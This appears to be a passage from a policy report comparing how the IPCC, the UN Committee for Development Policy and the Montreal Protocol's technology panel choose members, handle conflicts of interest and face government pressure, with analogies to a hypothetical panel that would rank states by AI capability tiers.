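Outside experts review the authors' first draft, and then both experts and governments review the second. CarbonCopy reports that the Sixth Assessment received over 70,000 comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so a state can check how authors handled an objection.

Governments then approve the summary for policymakers. At a session of the working group, delegates discuss the text line by line until they agree on it. The session should consult the coordinating lead authors, because the summary has to stay consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without line-by-line discussion, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. A delegation can therefore change how the summary presents a finding, within what the chapters support, but it cannot rewrite a chapter. Changes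 to the summary can still affect the chapters, because after acceptance the authors may change a chapter where necessary to match the summary.

This gives a state with no authors in a report a different reason to accept it, since the state's delegate could take part in settling the wording. The German press agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), notes that after approval the findings count as a factual basis that all governments recognise. Governments can repudiate such findings less easily than a report they merely received.

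Approval also exposes the text to political bargaining. *Politics of approval*, a chapter on the IPCC, describes the approval session as where political struggle over climate change is most visible. Governments also exert influence earlier, when they elect the Bureau, approve the outline, nominate authors and review drafts. The need for consensus can make even small matters hard to settle. In Lima, governments could not approve the minutes of their two previous sessions, largely because they disagreed about using words such as "many" and "most" to describe support for a position.

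Line-by-line approval suits an assessment because an assessment does not put states in categories. If governments approved a list of AI capability tiers this way, each would be negotiating its own tier.

### The dispute over the timetable

The hardest argument about inclusion in the Seventh Assessment has been over dates. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, and the next one ends at a UN climate conference in late 2028. In January 2024, the governments decided that the final synthesis report would appear by late 2029 (Hindustan Times, *IPCC to deliver 'synthesis' report only by end of 2029*), but left the detailed dates of the three working group reports for later. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), they have failed to set those dates at six sessions in a row, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

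Governments that want more time argue that the schedule would exclude them in practice. In countries with few specialists, the same national experts and officials often review the drafts of all three reports. CarbonCopy quotes Delta Merner of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, as saying that in small teams the same people often both write and review. The plan gave each review at least eight weeks, with only three or four days between the reviews of the second drafts. The objectors wanted at least 12 weeks for government reviews, a month between reviews, and about six more months for the reports. They warned that otherwise fewer countries would comment and the reports would reflect fewer regional circumstances.

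The co-chairs replied that the schedule was not unusually short. It allowed 128 to 147 weeks between the authors' first meeting and approval, compared with 119 to 146 in the Sixth Assessment's original plan. They also revised it to hold the approval sessions about two months apart, in May, July and September 2028. Supporters of the schedule argued that a longer one would leave authors with more literature to assess, and that the extra work would fall hardest on those from developing countries. The authors, who are volunteers, had to plan their teaching and research without knowing the dates.

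States with small teams are on both sides of the dispute over the schedule. Kenya has been among the strongest advocates of more time. Its representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, said in the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (October 2026) that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". But Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute, reported that most countries in Lima favoured the faster schedule, including least developed countries and small island states, which thought that dedicated efforts would do more for inclusion than delay. After Addis Ababa, the least developed countries' negotiating group warned that delay could keep the latest science out of the stocktake. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus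 as supporters of publishing the second and third reports in 2029. Several of these are large oil producers, and India and Russia have far bigger scientific establishments than most of the countries that wanted the faster schedule.

Some participants therefore see the concern for inclusion as a pretext. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, called it a "stalling tactic" by some countries. Russia's economy ministry said the focus on oil producers was a deliberate misrepresentation, and argued that tying the reports to UN negotiations threatened the panel's independence. The complaint about small teams can be accurate whatever the motives of the governments that repeat it, and it can be addressed without delaying the reports. Zambia suggested finishing the reports in time for the stocktake while avoiding overlapping reviews and strengthening support for developing countries. Guinea, Tanzania and the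 Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions.

The negotiations have also excluded people. The session in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025 ran more than 30 hours past its scheduled end. The Addis Ababa session also overran, and some smaller delegations had to leave early. Jim Skea, the panel's chair, suspended it with four possible timetables under discussion. Bomzan (2026) describes them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the advocacy organisation Third World Network. Two would finish all three reports by October 2028. The other two would move the mitigation report to February or July 2029, and the later option would also move the impacts report to April 2029.

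In early December 2026 the governments met online and agreed a budget for 2027, but postponed talks on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called this announcement optimistic and even misleading, because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

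### American authors without their government

The United States began to withdraw from the IPCC's work shortly before the call for authors. In February 2025 the Trump administration refused to let officials attend the Hangzhou session, including Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist and a co-chair of the mitigation group. The administration also ended the contract for the group's technical support unit, to which President Biden had committed roughly $1.5 million a year. Tandon cites a report that Trump ordered scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the US Global Change Research Program to stop their work on IPCC assessments.

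This disrupted the usual federal process for nominating authors, and nominations went through observer organisations instead. American universities that already had observer status formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society. The alliance ran its own call for candidates. The Geophysical Union did not become an observer itself until October 2025, when the IPCC admitted it and 19 other organisations at its Lima session.

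The Seventh Assessment has 55 authors at US institutions, down from 74 in the Sixth, and the United States fell from first place to second, behind the United Kingdom. Part of the drop is among federal scientists. NOAA had eight authors in the Sixth and has one in the Seventh, who is listed as having retired from the agency in April 2025. The selection rules kept American expertise available, but less of it comes from federal agencies. Calvin also kept her elected post and spoke as co-chair in Lima.

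The United States, until then the panel's biggest funder, quit in January 2026, according to the Reuters report. It is unclear what quitting means, because Appendix A defines the IPCC's members as all countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization. In practice, the government can stop attending and paying. If it stays away, American scientists will have helped write the chapters, but no American official will have taken part in approving the summaries, and a later administration could say it never agreed to them.

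## Appointing a small committee that classifies countries: the Committee for Development Policy

The 24 experts on the UN's Committee for Development Policy review the list of least developed countries (LDCs). The UN Secretary-General chooses the candidates, and no region has reserved seats. Governments negotiate the wording of the IPCC's summaries but not the committee's findings. They decide what to do with a recommendation afterwards, through the Economic and Social Council and the General Assembly.

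### Who chooses the 24 members

The committee took its present form in July 1998, when the UN Economic and Social Council renamed and reorganised the older Committee for Development Planning. Under the Council's *Further measures for the restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations* (1998), the Secretary-General nominates 24 independent experts after consulting interested governments, and the Council approves them for three years. Members should cover economic development, social development and environmental protection, partly so that the committee does not have to hire consultants. The only requirement on representation is "an adequate geographical and gender balance", with no numerical targets.

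The Council could have written a stricter rule, as it did in the same resolution for another committee of 24 experts, on energy and natural resources. Governments nominated that committee's members. Six seats went to African states, five to Asian states, four to Latin America and the Caribbean, three to Eastern Europe, and six to Western Europe and others, a UN group that includes Canada and Australia.

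The Council chose members for both committees on 16 December 1998, and the UN Economic and Social Council's *Provisional summary record of the 50th meeting* (1999) shows how differently the two methods worked. For the energy committee, delegates argued over whether a regional group had to endorse a candidate whom a government proposed during the meeting, and whether candidates had to submit a biography. The Council elected people from 20 countries and left the other seats empty for lack of nominations. Judging by the countries named, three of the six African seats and one of the five Asian seats stayed vacant, while every other region filled its seats.

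All the seats on the Committee for Development Policy were filled, but governments questioned the choice of members. The Council had ended the terms of the old committee's members after long negotiations, and the United States representative was surprised that nearly two thirds of the nominees had served on it. He asked what criteria the Secretariat had used and how it had consulted governments. A UN official replied that the Secretariat had reviewed at least 60 candidates, and that the heavy workload and lack of pay had put people off. He said the Secretariat had valued continuity and technical skill because tasks such as calculating the new vulnerability index were highly technical. The record of his answer includes nothing about consulting governments.

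About a quarter of the nominees were women. The official said that the Secretariat could not find more women with the right qualifications while keeping the geographical distribution fair. Bangladesh proposed a first term of two years instead of three, so the imbalance would not last as long. Mozambique's representative pointed out that nothing guaranteed a better balance afterwards. The Council accepted the shorter term and approved every name on the list.

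The Council received 24 names for 24 seats, so it had no candidates to choose between. The Secretary-General's staff can plan the mix of skills, regions and sexes across the whole committee from one office, an advantage the Montreal panel and the IPCC lack. But outsiders cannot see which candidates the office passed over, or why. Regional politics still affects approval, because the Assembly elects the Council's 54 members in fixed regional proportions, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects 20 New Members to Economic and Social Council* sets out.

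### The present members

The current members serve from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2027, a term that includes the next review of the list, in 2027. The United Nations' *Economic and Social Council Elects Members of Subsidiary Organs* gives their names and nationalities. By UN regional group, seven come from Africa, six from Asia and the Pacific, five from Western Europe and others, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Eastern Europe. Although no quota applies, each total is within one seat of the share the Council fixed for the energy committee in 1998.

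Four members come from countries that were on the LDC list when their term began: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Guinea-Bissau and Malawi. The Montreal panel has no members from LDCs. Eleven of the committee's 24 members are women, up from about a quarter in 1998, and the committee has kept its regional spread. Either the pool of qualified women has grown a great deal since then, or the Secretariat did not search thoroughly in 1998.

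The UN's announcement does not name members' employers, and counting members by workplace instead of nationality would make the committee look more Western. Ha-Joon Chang, a South Korean who counts toward Asia, has taught for decades at British universities. José Antonio Ocampo, the Colombian chair, is a professor at Columbia University in New York. Counting just these two by workplace would raise the Western group from five seats to seven, and leave Asia and the Pacific with five and Latin America and the Caribbean with three. Some other members, such as Debapriya Bhattacharya, a fellow at the Centre for Policy Dialogue in Dhaka, work in their home countries.

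The committee has to judge how leaving the list of least developed countries would affect a poor country's economy and public services, and economists in Dhaka or Lilongwe can know as much about that as economists in Paris. The Secretary-General's staff therefore gives up little expertise when it looks for members outside rich countries, which probably explains how a loose rule has produced a wide geographic spread of members.

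### How Laos left the list

Laos joined the list when the UN created it in 1971 and left on 24 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Laos ends 55 years on UN list of least developed countries* gives the figures behind the decision. At each three-yearly review the committee compares a country's statistics with three thresholds:

| Criterion | Threshold for leaving, 2024 review | Laos | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
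| Gross national income per head | At least $1,306 | $2,503 | $2,684 |
| Human assets index (health and education) | At least 66 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| Economic and environmental vulnerability index | At most 32 | 29.8 | 21.9 |

A country normally needs to pass two of the three criteria, and Laos and Bangladesh passed all of them. It also has to qualify at two reviews in a row, so that a temporary gain, such as a rise in the price of its main export, does not remove it from the list. Between the reviews, its government can put its case to the committee, including what the country would lose. After the second review, the committee's recommendation goes to the Council for endorsement. The Assembly then takes note of it, which starts the preparatory period.

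The Assembly approved Laos's graduation in 2021 and gave it five years to prepare. Because reviews take place every three years, Laos must have qualified in 2018 and 2021, so it took about eight years to graduate after first qualifying. The committee monitors countries while they prepare to graduate and after they do. Its *Enhanced monitoring of countries that are graduating or have graduated* (2025) covers six countries that were preparing to graduate and two, Bhutan and São Tomé and Príncipe, that had recently graduated.

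Some benefits also continue for a time. Members of the World Trade Organization have given graduates three years to adjust to its rules, and Laos can draw on a trade support programme for up to five years, according to the WTO (2026). Lao garment makers selling to the European Union may still face higher tariffs and tighter rules on where their products are made.

Laos is only the ninth country to graduate. Botswana left the list in 1994, Cabo Verde in 2007, and the Maldives, Samoa, Equatorial Guinea, Vanuatu, Bhutan and São Tomé and Príncipe between 2011 and 2024. Of the 43 countries still on the list, 13 are on the path to leaving.

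### Where governments keep control

A country joins the list only if it agrees. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe are reported to have declined although they met the criteria. A country that has qualified to leave cannot veto its removal, but it can ask for more time, and the political bodies have often granted it. They postponed Djibouti's graduation in 2024 and have extended the preparatory periods of countries that already had a graduation date.

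Solomon Islands received three more years in 2023, after natural disasters and internal instability. LightCastle Partners, a Bangladeshi consultancy, reports in *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* (2026) that Angola obtained a similar delay through diplomatic channels after an oil price shock. Angola is not among the 13 countries that the WTO describes as on the path to graduation.

Bangladesh joined the list of least developed countries (LDCs) in 1975, and in 2021 the committee recommended that it leave in 2024. The date has since moved twice, first by two years because of the pandemic and then by three years to November 2029, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation postponed by 3 years to November 2029*. After the first postponement, business groups campaigned for a further delay, as Khatun (2026) recounts in *Deferring Bangladesh’s LDC graduation and the road ahead*. The interim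 government of Muhammad Yunus at first seemed to favour a delay but later decided against it.

An elected government took office in Bangladesh in February 2026 and requested an extension on 18 February. It used the crisis procedure that the United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status* describes as part of the committee's monitoring of graduating countries. The government cited nine shocks. LightCastle Partners reports that the committee had considered four of them in 2024, including the pandemic's after-effects and the war in Ukraine, and had seen no need for an extension. The other five had emerged or worsened since. One was the war in Iran, which threatened the supply of liquefied natural gas from Qatar, the source of 78 per cent of Bangladesh's imports of the fuel.

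The committee published its answer in early June. A government press release reported a positive position on an extension to November 2029, but the assessment, quoted in The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026), supported a shorter extension than Bangladesh wanted. The committee acknowledged that all five earlier extensions had lasted three years. However, it reasoned that Bangladesh was far above the thresholds and that a long stay on the list would delay the gains from learning to compete without trade preferences.

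The Council passed the requests of Bangladesh and Nepal to the Assembly by consensus on 21 July. Nepal had applied only on 15 May, according to the United Nations' *Nepal graduation status*. On 29 October Uruguay introduced a draft resolution for the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. France, Canada and the European Union supported it but also called for reforms in Bangladesh. Nobody objected, and both countries received the full three years.

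LightCastle Partners reports that the committee has also said it will not support another extension for Bangladesh. The warning has little force because the Assembly makes the final decision and has already granted a longer delay than the committee preferred. The committee cannot make reform a condition of graduation either. If Bangladesh still meets the criteria in 2029, it graduates whether or not it has repaired its banks, where bad loans rose from 30.6 to 32.26 per cent of lending in the first three months of 2026.

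The statistics do not explain why Laos graduated in November 2026 and Bangladesh did not. In the 2024 review, Laos was only 2.2 points inside the vulnerability threshold, while Bangladesh was about ten points inside it. Laos also had public debt of 87 per cent of GDP in 2025 and spent 16 per cent of its budget on interest, compared with 10 per cent on health and education together. Yet the Assembly's October resolution did not cover Laos, whose ambassador to the WTO welcomed graduation as a historic milestone. The crisis procedure responds to a government's request, so a government's wishes can matter more than how narrowly its country has qualified.

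### Do governments object to the members or to the cost?

Governments would probably complain about the committee's members if they believed that its membership decided these cases. Bangladesh's nine grounds concerned wars, trade, finance, banks, refugees and its own political transition, not the committee's members, and the government did not dispute its scores.

Having a national on the committee does not seem to have made much difference either. Mirdha's *Clear reform progress essential, says Debapriya* reports that Bhattacharya is Bangladeshi and leads the committee's monitoring of graduating countries. Nepal has no member, but the Assembly gave it the same extension in the same resolution. Nepal may have benefited from joining a larger country's request, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the committee favoured a shorter delay than Bangladesh wanted, which would be surprising if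 having a national on the committee had decided the matter.

LightCastle Partners cites projections by UN Trade and Development that Bangladesh's exports would fall by 28 per cent if graduation moved the country from LDC terms to the EU's standard scheme for developing countries, and by 32 per cent if it lost preferences altogether. The EU, which buys around two thirds of Bangladesh's exports, keeps duty-free access open for three years after graduation, so the delay presumably moves that loss from 2029 to 2032.

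None of the three criteria measures how much a country would lose by leaving the least developed country (LDC) category. The governments of Bangladesh and Nepal relied on this gap when they argued that meeting the thresholds did not make them ready to leave, as Outlook India's *UN Extends Bangladesh, Nepal LDC Graduation Deadline To 2029* reports. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* makes the opposing case that the UN bodies only have to decide whether a country qualifies, however unprepared its government believes it is, and that Bangladesh had already failed to make full use of one extension. The two sides agree on the figures but disagree about whether readiness should affect the date, so different committee members could not have settled the dispute by calculating more carefully.

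The evidence has limits. A government that wants the committee's support may keep its doubts about the members private to avoid insulting them. Regional balance may also have prevented grievances, since 17 of the 24 members come from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Governments did raise questions about membership at the 1998 meeting, but that was at the time of appointment, when no country's status was at stake.

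The three bodies group countries differently, so the shares in this table are not directly comparable.

| | Montreal Protocol technology panel | IPCC author teams | Committee for Development Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 21 members in 2026, with about 20 to 40 more on each of five committees | 664 authors and editors for the Seventh Assessment | 24 members |
| Who nominates | Governments; the panel's co-chairs may propose people if the candidate's government agrees | Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected officers | The UN Secretary-General, after consulting governments |
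| Who appoints | The Meeting of the Parties | The elected officers of each working group | The Economic and Social Council |
| Balance rule | About 50 per cent from Article 5 parties | At least one and normally two or more developing-country authors on each chapter team | "Adequate" geographical and gender balance, with no numbers |
| Actual balance | 10 of 21 from Article 5 parties (48 per cent) | 51 per cent from developing countries and economies in transition; 42 per cent work in the global south | 17 of 24 from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean (71 per cent), including one member each from Japan and South Korea |
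| Who can overrule | The parties, who in 2026 approved little more than half of the panel's lowest funding estimate | Governments, which approve the summaries line by line but cannot rewrite the chapters | The Council and the General Assembly, which can postpone a graduation; a country can also refuse to join the list |

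## Handling members' ties to governments and companies

The three bodies' rules on geographic balance do not cover whom members work for. For example, half the members of a refrigeration panel could come from developing countries even if every member worked for a company that sells refrigerants.

An expert body can exclude people with ties to governments or companies, or admit them on conditions. Exclusion is easy to explain to outsiders, but it shuts out much of the expertise in fields where firms hold the practical knowledge. The chemist who knows whether a new foam insulates as well as the old one probably works for a company that sells one of them. If the body admits the chemist, it needs to know about the job and have a way to keep the chemist out of decisions that affect the employer. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel (TEAP) and the IPCC both admit people with ties, under rules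 that differ in some important details.

### The Montreal panel's rules

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments*, a 2010 review of the IPCC by an organisation of national science academies, noted in passing that some of the ozone treaty's panels had a code of conduct against conflicts of interest but did not require members to file disclosure forms. The parties asked TEAP for better rules on recusal (withdrawing a member from part of the work) and adopted them in 2012 with the new terms of reference.

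Under those terms, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a conflict of interest is a current interest that, in the opinion of a reasonable person, significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage, or appears to do either. The interests of a member's partner and dependants also count.

Members must agree to the rules in writing. Every year they disclose any potential conflicts and the source of any funding for their participation, and they must report any material change within 30 days. The interests to disclose include patents, shares, research grants, and jobs or consultancies, paid or unpaid, with any organisation that has a stake in the panel's subject. Members must also disclose advising a government on implementing the protocol, and paid work for the agencies that help developing countries adopt substitutes. The agency work is a potential conflict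 because TEAP estimates how much money the Multilateral Fund needs, and a consultant to those agencies could gain from a larger fund.

A member may refuse to disclose information on grounds of national security, court proceedings, future patent rights, or commercial or government confidentiality. The member must then declare the refusal, and the panel must exclude them completely from discussions and decisions on related topics.

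The bar on current representatives of a party does not cover every government employee, since a scientist at a public laboratory does not necessarily represent the state in negotiations. Governments also keep their power over whether members' terms are renewed. Nine of the panel's 21 members had terms ending in 2026, and six of them came from Article 5 parties, so most of the panel's developing-country members needed a new nomination that year. A disclosure rule also cannot settle one state's objection to another's candidate, such as Ukraine's objection to a Russian nominee for the UN's AI panel.

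Holding a strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest. The parties expected members to hold different views and wanted TEAP to balance them as far as possible. Without this rule, almost any specialist could be challenged, because people who have studied fumigants for 20 years usually have a view on them. Past interests that can no longer affect a member's judgement do not count either, nor does the mere possibility of a future job.

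When someone questions a member's position, the member and the co-chairs first try to settle the matter. They can consult an advisory body consisting of the two co-chairs of the parties' working group and the president of the bureau of the parties' annual meeting. If that fails, TEAP can recuse one of its own members by a three-fourths majority. The member in question does not vote, so on a panel of 21 recusal takes 15 of the other 20 votes, and six colleagues can prevent it. Dismissing a member takes only two thirds, or 14 votes, which is odd because recusal is the milder measure. A committee's co-chairs can recuse its ordinary members themselves, and those members can appeal to the full panel.

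A panel can still use a recused member's knowledge. It can bar the member from a decision but let them join the discussion, and even a fully recused member may answer questions if the panel asks.

### What company experts bring, and the suspicion they attract

The disclaimer in TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) refers to "the companies and organizations that employ" the members, and much of the report draws on information that industry holds. The fire suppression committee used data from civil aviation, oil and gas, nuclear power and shipbreaking to estimate that supplies of halon 1301, the type used in aircraft engines and cargo holds, will run out around 2035, give or take four years. Some of the data may have come through the UN's aviation agency, which worked with the committee, so the estimate is clearer evidence of the panel's dependence on industry's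 records than of what company employees on the panel contributed.

The medical and chemicals committee has identified at least ten companies working on inhalers with less harmful propellants, and it warns that small manufacturers in poorer countries may lack the licences and investment to follow. It also handled confidential information when it reviewed the steam plasma process that Canada put forward. The submission said the process had worked on more than 60 compounds, including brominated ones, but the committee found no supporting data for the brominated compounds and limited its recommendation to groups of substances with test results.

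Critics of company membership worry that employees will exaggerate how hard it is to replace a product. The European Union's question about PFAS in July 2026 touched on this concern, although it did not accuse any member. TEAP had reported that the EU's planned restrictions would ban critical substitutes for halon unless regulators granted exemptions. The EU's draft opinion proposed a 12-year exemption for one substitute in hand-held aircraft extinguishers and none for a blend that might one day protect cargo holds. Manufacturers of these chemicals would welcome such a warning, but airlines would also have a safety problem if the substitutes disappeared. The warning may be correct regardless of who employs the people who wrote it, but readers need to know the employers to judge it. The terms of reference help by requiring the panel's published matrix of expertise to include members' affiliations.

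### The 2010 review and the IPCC's policy

In 2010 the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest or disclosure policy for its chair, its other elected officers, its authors or the staff who supported the working groups. The rules of its parent agencies covered only the Secretariat. The InterAcademy Council found no such policy for authors of two other large assessments either, the Global Biodiversity Assessment and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment.

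Several people who gave evidence to the review were worried about the gap. Critics had questioned the position of the chair, Rajendra Pachauri, who advised energy companies and sat on their boards. They had also questioned whether authors should review their own work. The council did not investigate these claims, which lay outside its mandate, but it recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports. Pachauri said he had been cleared of any conflict and had given away his board fees, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2010). When asked at a United Nations press conference whether he would step down, he replied that specific actions were up to governments.

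The IPCC acted quickly, adopting a conflict-of-interest policy at its 33rd session and the procedures and disclosure form at its 34th, in Kampala in November 2011. The task group that drafted the policy had looked at the rules international organisations apply to their salaried staff, but judged them inappropriate for volunteer scientists and feared they would discourage people from taking part.

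The current text, which the IPCC (2024) last amended in Sofia, defines a conflict in much the same way as the Montreal rules but adds a narrower test, under which a conflict exists where a person "could secure a direct and material gain" through a report's conclusions. It treats a firmly held view as a bias, which the people selecting authors should balance with other views.

The IPCC requires coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors to submit a conflict-of-interest form before they are appointed and to report changes every year. The elected officers who select a working group's authors also judge their forms. An author who cannot resolve a conflict, for instance by selling shares or withdrawing from some discussions, normally cannot take part. The one exception is for a person who makes a "unique contribution" and whose conflict the IPCC can manage without harming the report.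 A special committee decides such cases and must publish the conflict and its reasons for tolerating it.

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest forms are confidential, and the Secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. Outsiders can see only the conflicts that the committee has formally tolerated. They have to trust the officers on all the others, even though the officers chose the authors and may be reluctant to lose them. The policy does not list contributing authors among the people it covers. The IPCC admits government employees but advises anyone who helped write a text not to approve it on a government's behalf.

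Little is public about how the system works in practice. According to the IPCC (2016), the committee examined additional information from one elected officer in 2013 and found no conflict. Most of the officers, though apparently not all, had submitted their yearly updates by then.

### An oil company's employee among the authors

One Seventh Assessment author is employed by Saudi Aramco. That case is a clearer test of the rules than the five authors Tandon counted at Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center.

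The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) requires authors to declare pay from any commercial entity with an interest in the subject, and any relevant interests of their employer that could appear to influence their judgement. An Aramco employee would have to declare both. Under the form, declaring an interest does not by itself mean there is a conflict.

The outcome then depends on which part of the policy the officers give more weight. A reasonable person could doubt the objectivity of an oil company's employee writing about the future of oil, which is enough for a potential conflict of interest. It is less clear that the employee would gain directly and materially. The chapter's wording would not raise the employee's salary, though a large shareholding in the company might come closer to such a gain. If the officers decide that there is only a bias, they can balance it with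 authors from elsewhere.

The employee's role also matters, because the policy considers how much influence a person has and whether responsibility is shared. One lead author among perhaps 15 on a chapter about crop yields is hardly a problem. The same person coordinating a chapter on fossil fuel demand would be a serious problem, and disclosure would not be enough. In cases between these, it is sensible to keep the author but have them withdraw from passages that relate to their employer's business. The published list of authors includes their employers, but outsiders cannot find out whether anyone required an author to withdraw.

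### Who pays, and what happens when money runs short

Unpaid service creates some of the ties that disclosure rules are meant to control. The IPCC pays its chair no salary, and the InterAcademy Council noted that all three chairs up to 2010 had significant professional responsibilities elsewhere. IPCC authors and TEAP members are also unpaid, so an employer can end their service by withdrawing its support, as the US government did with federal scientists on the IPCC in 2025.

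Money also affects who leads. Each IPCC working group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the government of one of them pays for five to ten full-time support staff. As of 2010, only developed countries had been willing to pay for them, and the co-chair from the paying country generally had particularly strong influence.

Trust funds are meant to offset some of this by helping experts from developing countries take part. In its draft record of the Lima session, the IPCC put its fund at 17.8 million Swiss francs at the start of 2025. By 21 October governments had contributed 2.9 million and the IPCC had spent 4.6 million, leaving about 16.1 million. The IPCC budgeted 12.1 million for 2026 and forecast 12.5 million for 2027. If it had spent the whole 2026 budget and received nothing more, it would have entered 2027 with about 4 million, a third of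 that year's forecast. The balance was likely to be higher, because governments were still contributing and spending had run well below the 2025 budget of 10.4 million.

Jim Skea, the panel's chair, told governments in Lima that steady contributions sustain participation from developing countries. If a shortage of travel money forced out a quarter of the roughly 339 Seventh Assessment authors from developing countries and economies in transition, their share of authors would fall from 51 to 44 per cent, the same as in the Sixth Assessment.

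The Montreal Protocol's trust fund is much smaller, with 4.7 million dollars in cash at the end of 2025. In August 2026 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat projected that this would fall to 3.9 million by the end of the year if parties paid 80 per cent of their contributions, and to 3.4 million if they paid 70 per cent. When such funds shrink, members backed by a company or a well-funded ministry can continue, while those who depend on the fund may have to stop. A panel can therefore lose both geographic balance and independence even if its rules stay the same.

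### Companies that train AI models

A panel that assigned states to AI capability tiers would find the choice harder, because many of the people with hands-on knowledge of the most capable models work for the companies that train them. University researchers can test a released model, but few have trained one that large.

The Montreal rules work well when an interest is narrow. If one firm owns a patented process, the panel can recuse that firm's employee and continue with the 20 other members. The line marking the top AI tier would affect every leading company, so the same rule would remove all their employees from the panel's main task. If the panel left recusal to a vote, these employees could protect each other. On a panel of 21 with seven company members, the other six could block the recusal of the seventh.

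Confidentiality would cause further exclusions, because company staff could rarely disclose unreleased models or training methods, and the Montreal rules bar a member who withholds such information from related work. Shares would matter more than they usually do for climate authors, since a tier that brought inspections or limits on training could directly affect a company's value. The IPCC's form already covers stock options. A researcher who left a company but kept its shares would still have a current interest. Neither body's rules would count a professor's hope of joining the company next year as a current interest, although that prospect might influence the professor just as much.

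Barring company staff would also change the panel's geographic makeup, because most of the excluded candidates would come from the United States and China. Those two governments could then object that nobody on the panel had ever trained a frontier model. Other states might trust the panel more, or might worry that it could not tell when a company was misleading it.

The Montreal panel's procedures offer a compromise by letting outsiders present information without becoming members. Company engineers could explain their methods and answer questions, then leave before the panel decided. This keeps their knowledge available, but it works only if some members understand the subject well enough to notice what the engineers leave out.

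Former company staff who had sold their shares could fill that role, as could current staff on leave if the panel paid them. Paying them would be expensive by the standards of treaty bodies. Ten engineers at an assumed $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million a year, nearly as much as the cash the Montreal trust fund was projected to hold at the end of 2026.

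## Whose data and analysis the experts rely on

Rules on seats and conflicts of interest cover a panel's members but not the data they use. Twenty experts from 20 countries may all rely on one institute's estimates or one team's model. Critics of such work may doubt the measurements or reject the rule applied to them. They often raise both objections together, but each needs a different answer.

### Ranking countries by their greenhouse gases

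In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ranked countries by their greenhouse gas emissions in *World Resources 1990-91*, using what it called newly assembled data. It concluded that developing countries together caused nearly half of global warming, and ranked Brazil, China and India among the five largest contributors. This surprised people who blamed global warming on rich countries' use of fossil fuels.

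Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. They objected mainly to how the institute credited countries for natural sinks, the oceans, forests and chemical reactions in the air that remove part of what people emit. The institute wanted to count only the emissions that remained, so it had to credit each country with a share of this removal. *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* (1992), a set of commentaries by Jodha, Brookfield and colleagues in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, explains in its introduction that the institute shared out the credits in proportion to emissions, so the biggest polluter got the biggest credit. Agarwal and Narain argued that the sinks belong to everyone, and shared out the credits by population.

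Suppose two countries emit 100 tonnes between them and nature absorbs 50. The rich country has 20 per cent of the people and emits 60 tonnes, and the poor one has 80 per cent and emits 40. The institute's rule credits the rich country with 30 tonnes of the absorption and the poor country with 20, so the poor country is responsible for 20 of the 50 tonnes that stay in the air, or 40 per cent. The population rule credits them with 10 and 40 tonnes, which makes the rich country responsible for all 50.

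The institute's rule had no effect on the ranking. If a country emits *e* out of a world total *E*, and nature absorbs *S*, the rule leaves the country with *e* − *S* × *e*/*E*, or *e* × (1 − *S*/*E*). Every country's total shrinks by the same factor, so the shares are the same as if the institute had ignored the sinks. For a country with population *p* out of a world total *P*, Agarwal and Narain's rule leaves *e* − *S* × *p*/*P*, which can be zero or less if the country is populous and has low emissions.

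Jodha, who worked at a mountain research centre in Kathmandu, compared the two results. The developing countries' shares below are calculated by subtraction.

| Share of net emissions | Credits by emissions (World Resources Institute) | Credits by population (Agarwal and Narain) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 per cent | 27.4 per cent |
| China | 6.4 per cent | 0.57 per cent |
| All developed countries | 52.6 per cent | 67 per cent |
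| All developing countries | 47.4 per cent | 33 per cent |

The change of rule raised the developed countries' share of responsibility by about 14 percentage points. Agarwal and Narain also objected that the institute had extrapolated from deforestation figures for single years, some of them out of date, when annual averages would have been more suitable. Correcting for this raised the developed countries' share by another 11.5 points, to 78.5 per cent. Better forest records could in principle settle the dispute over deforestation, but measurement cannot settle whether everyone has an equal claim to the oceans' capacity to absorb carbon.

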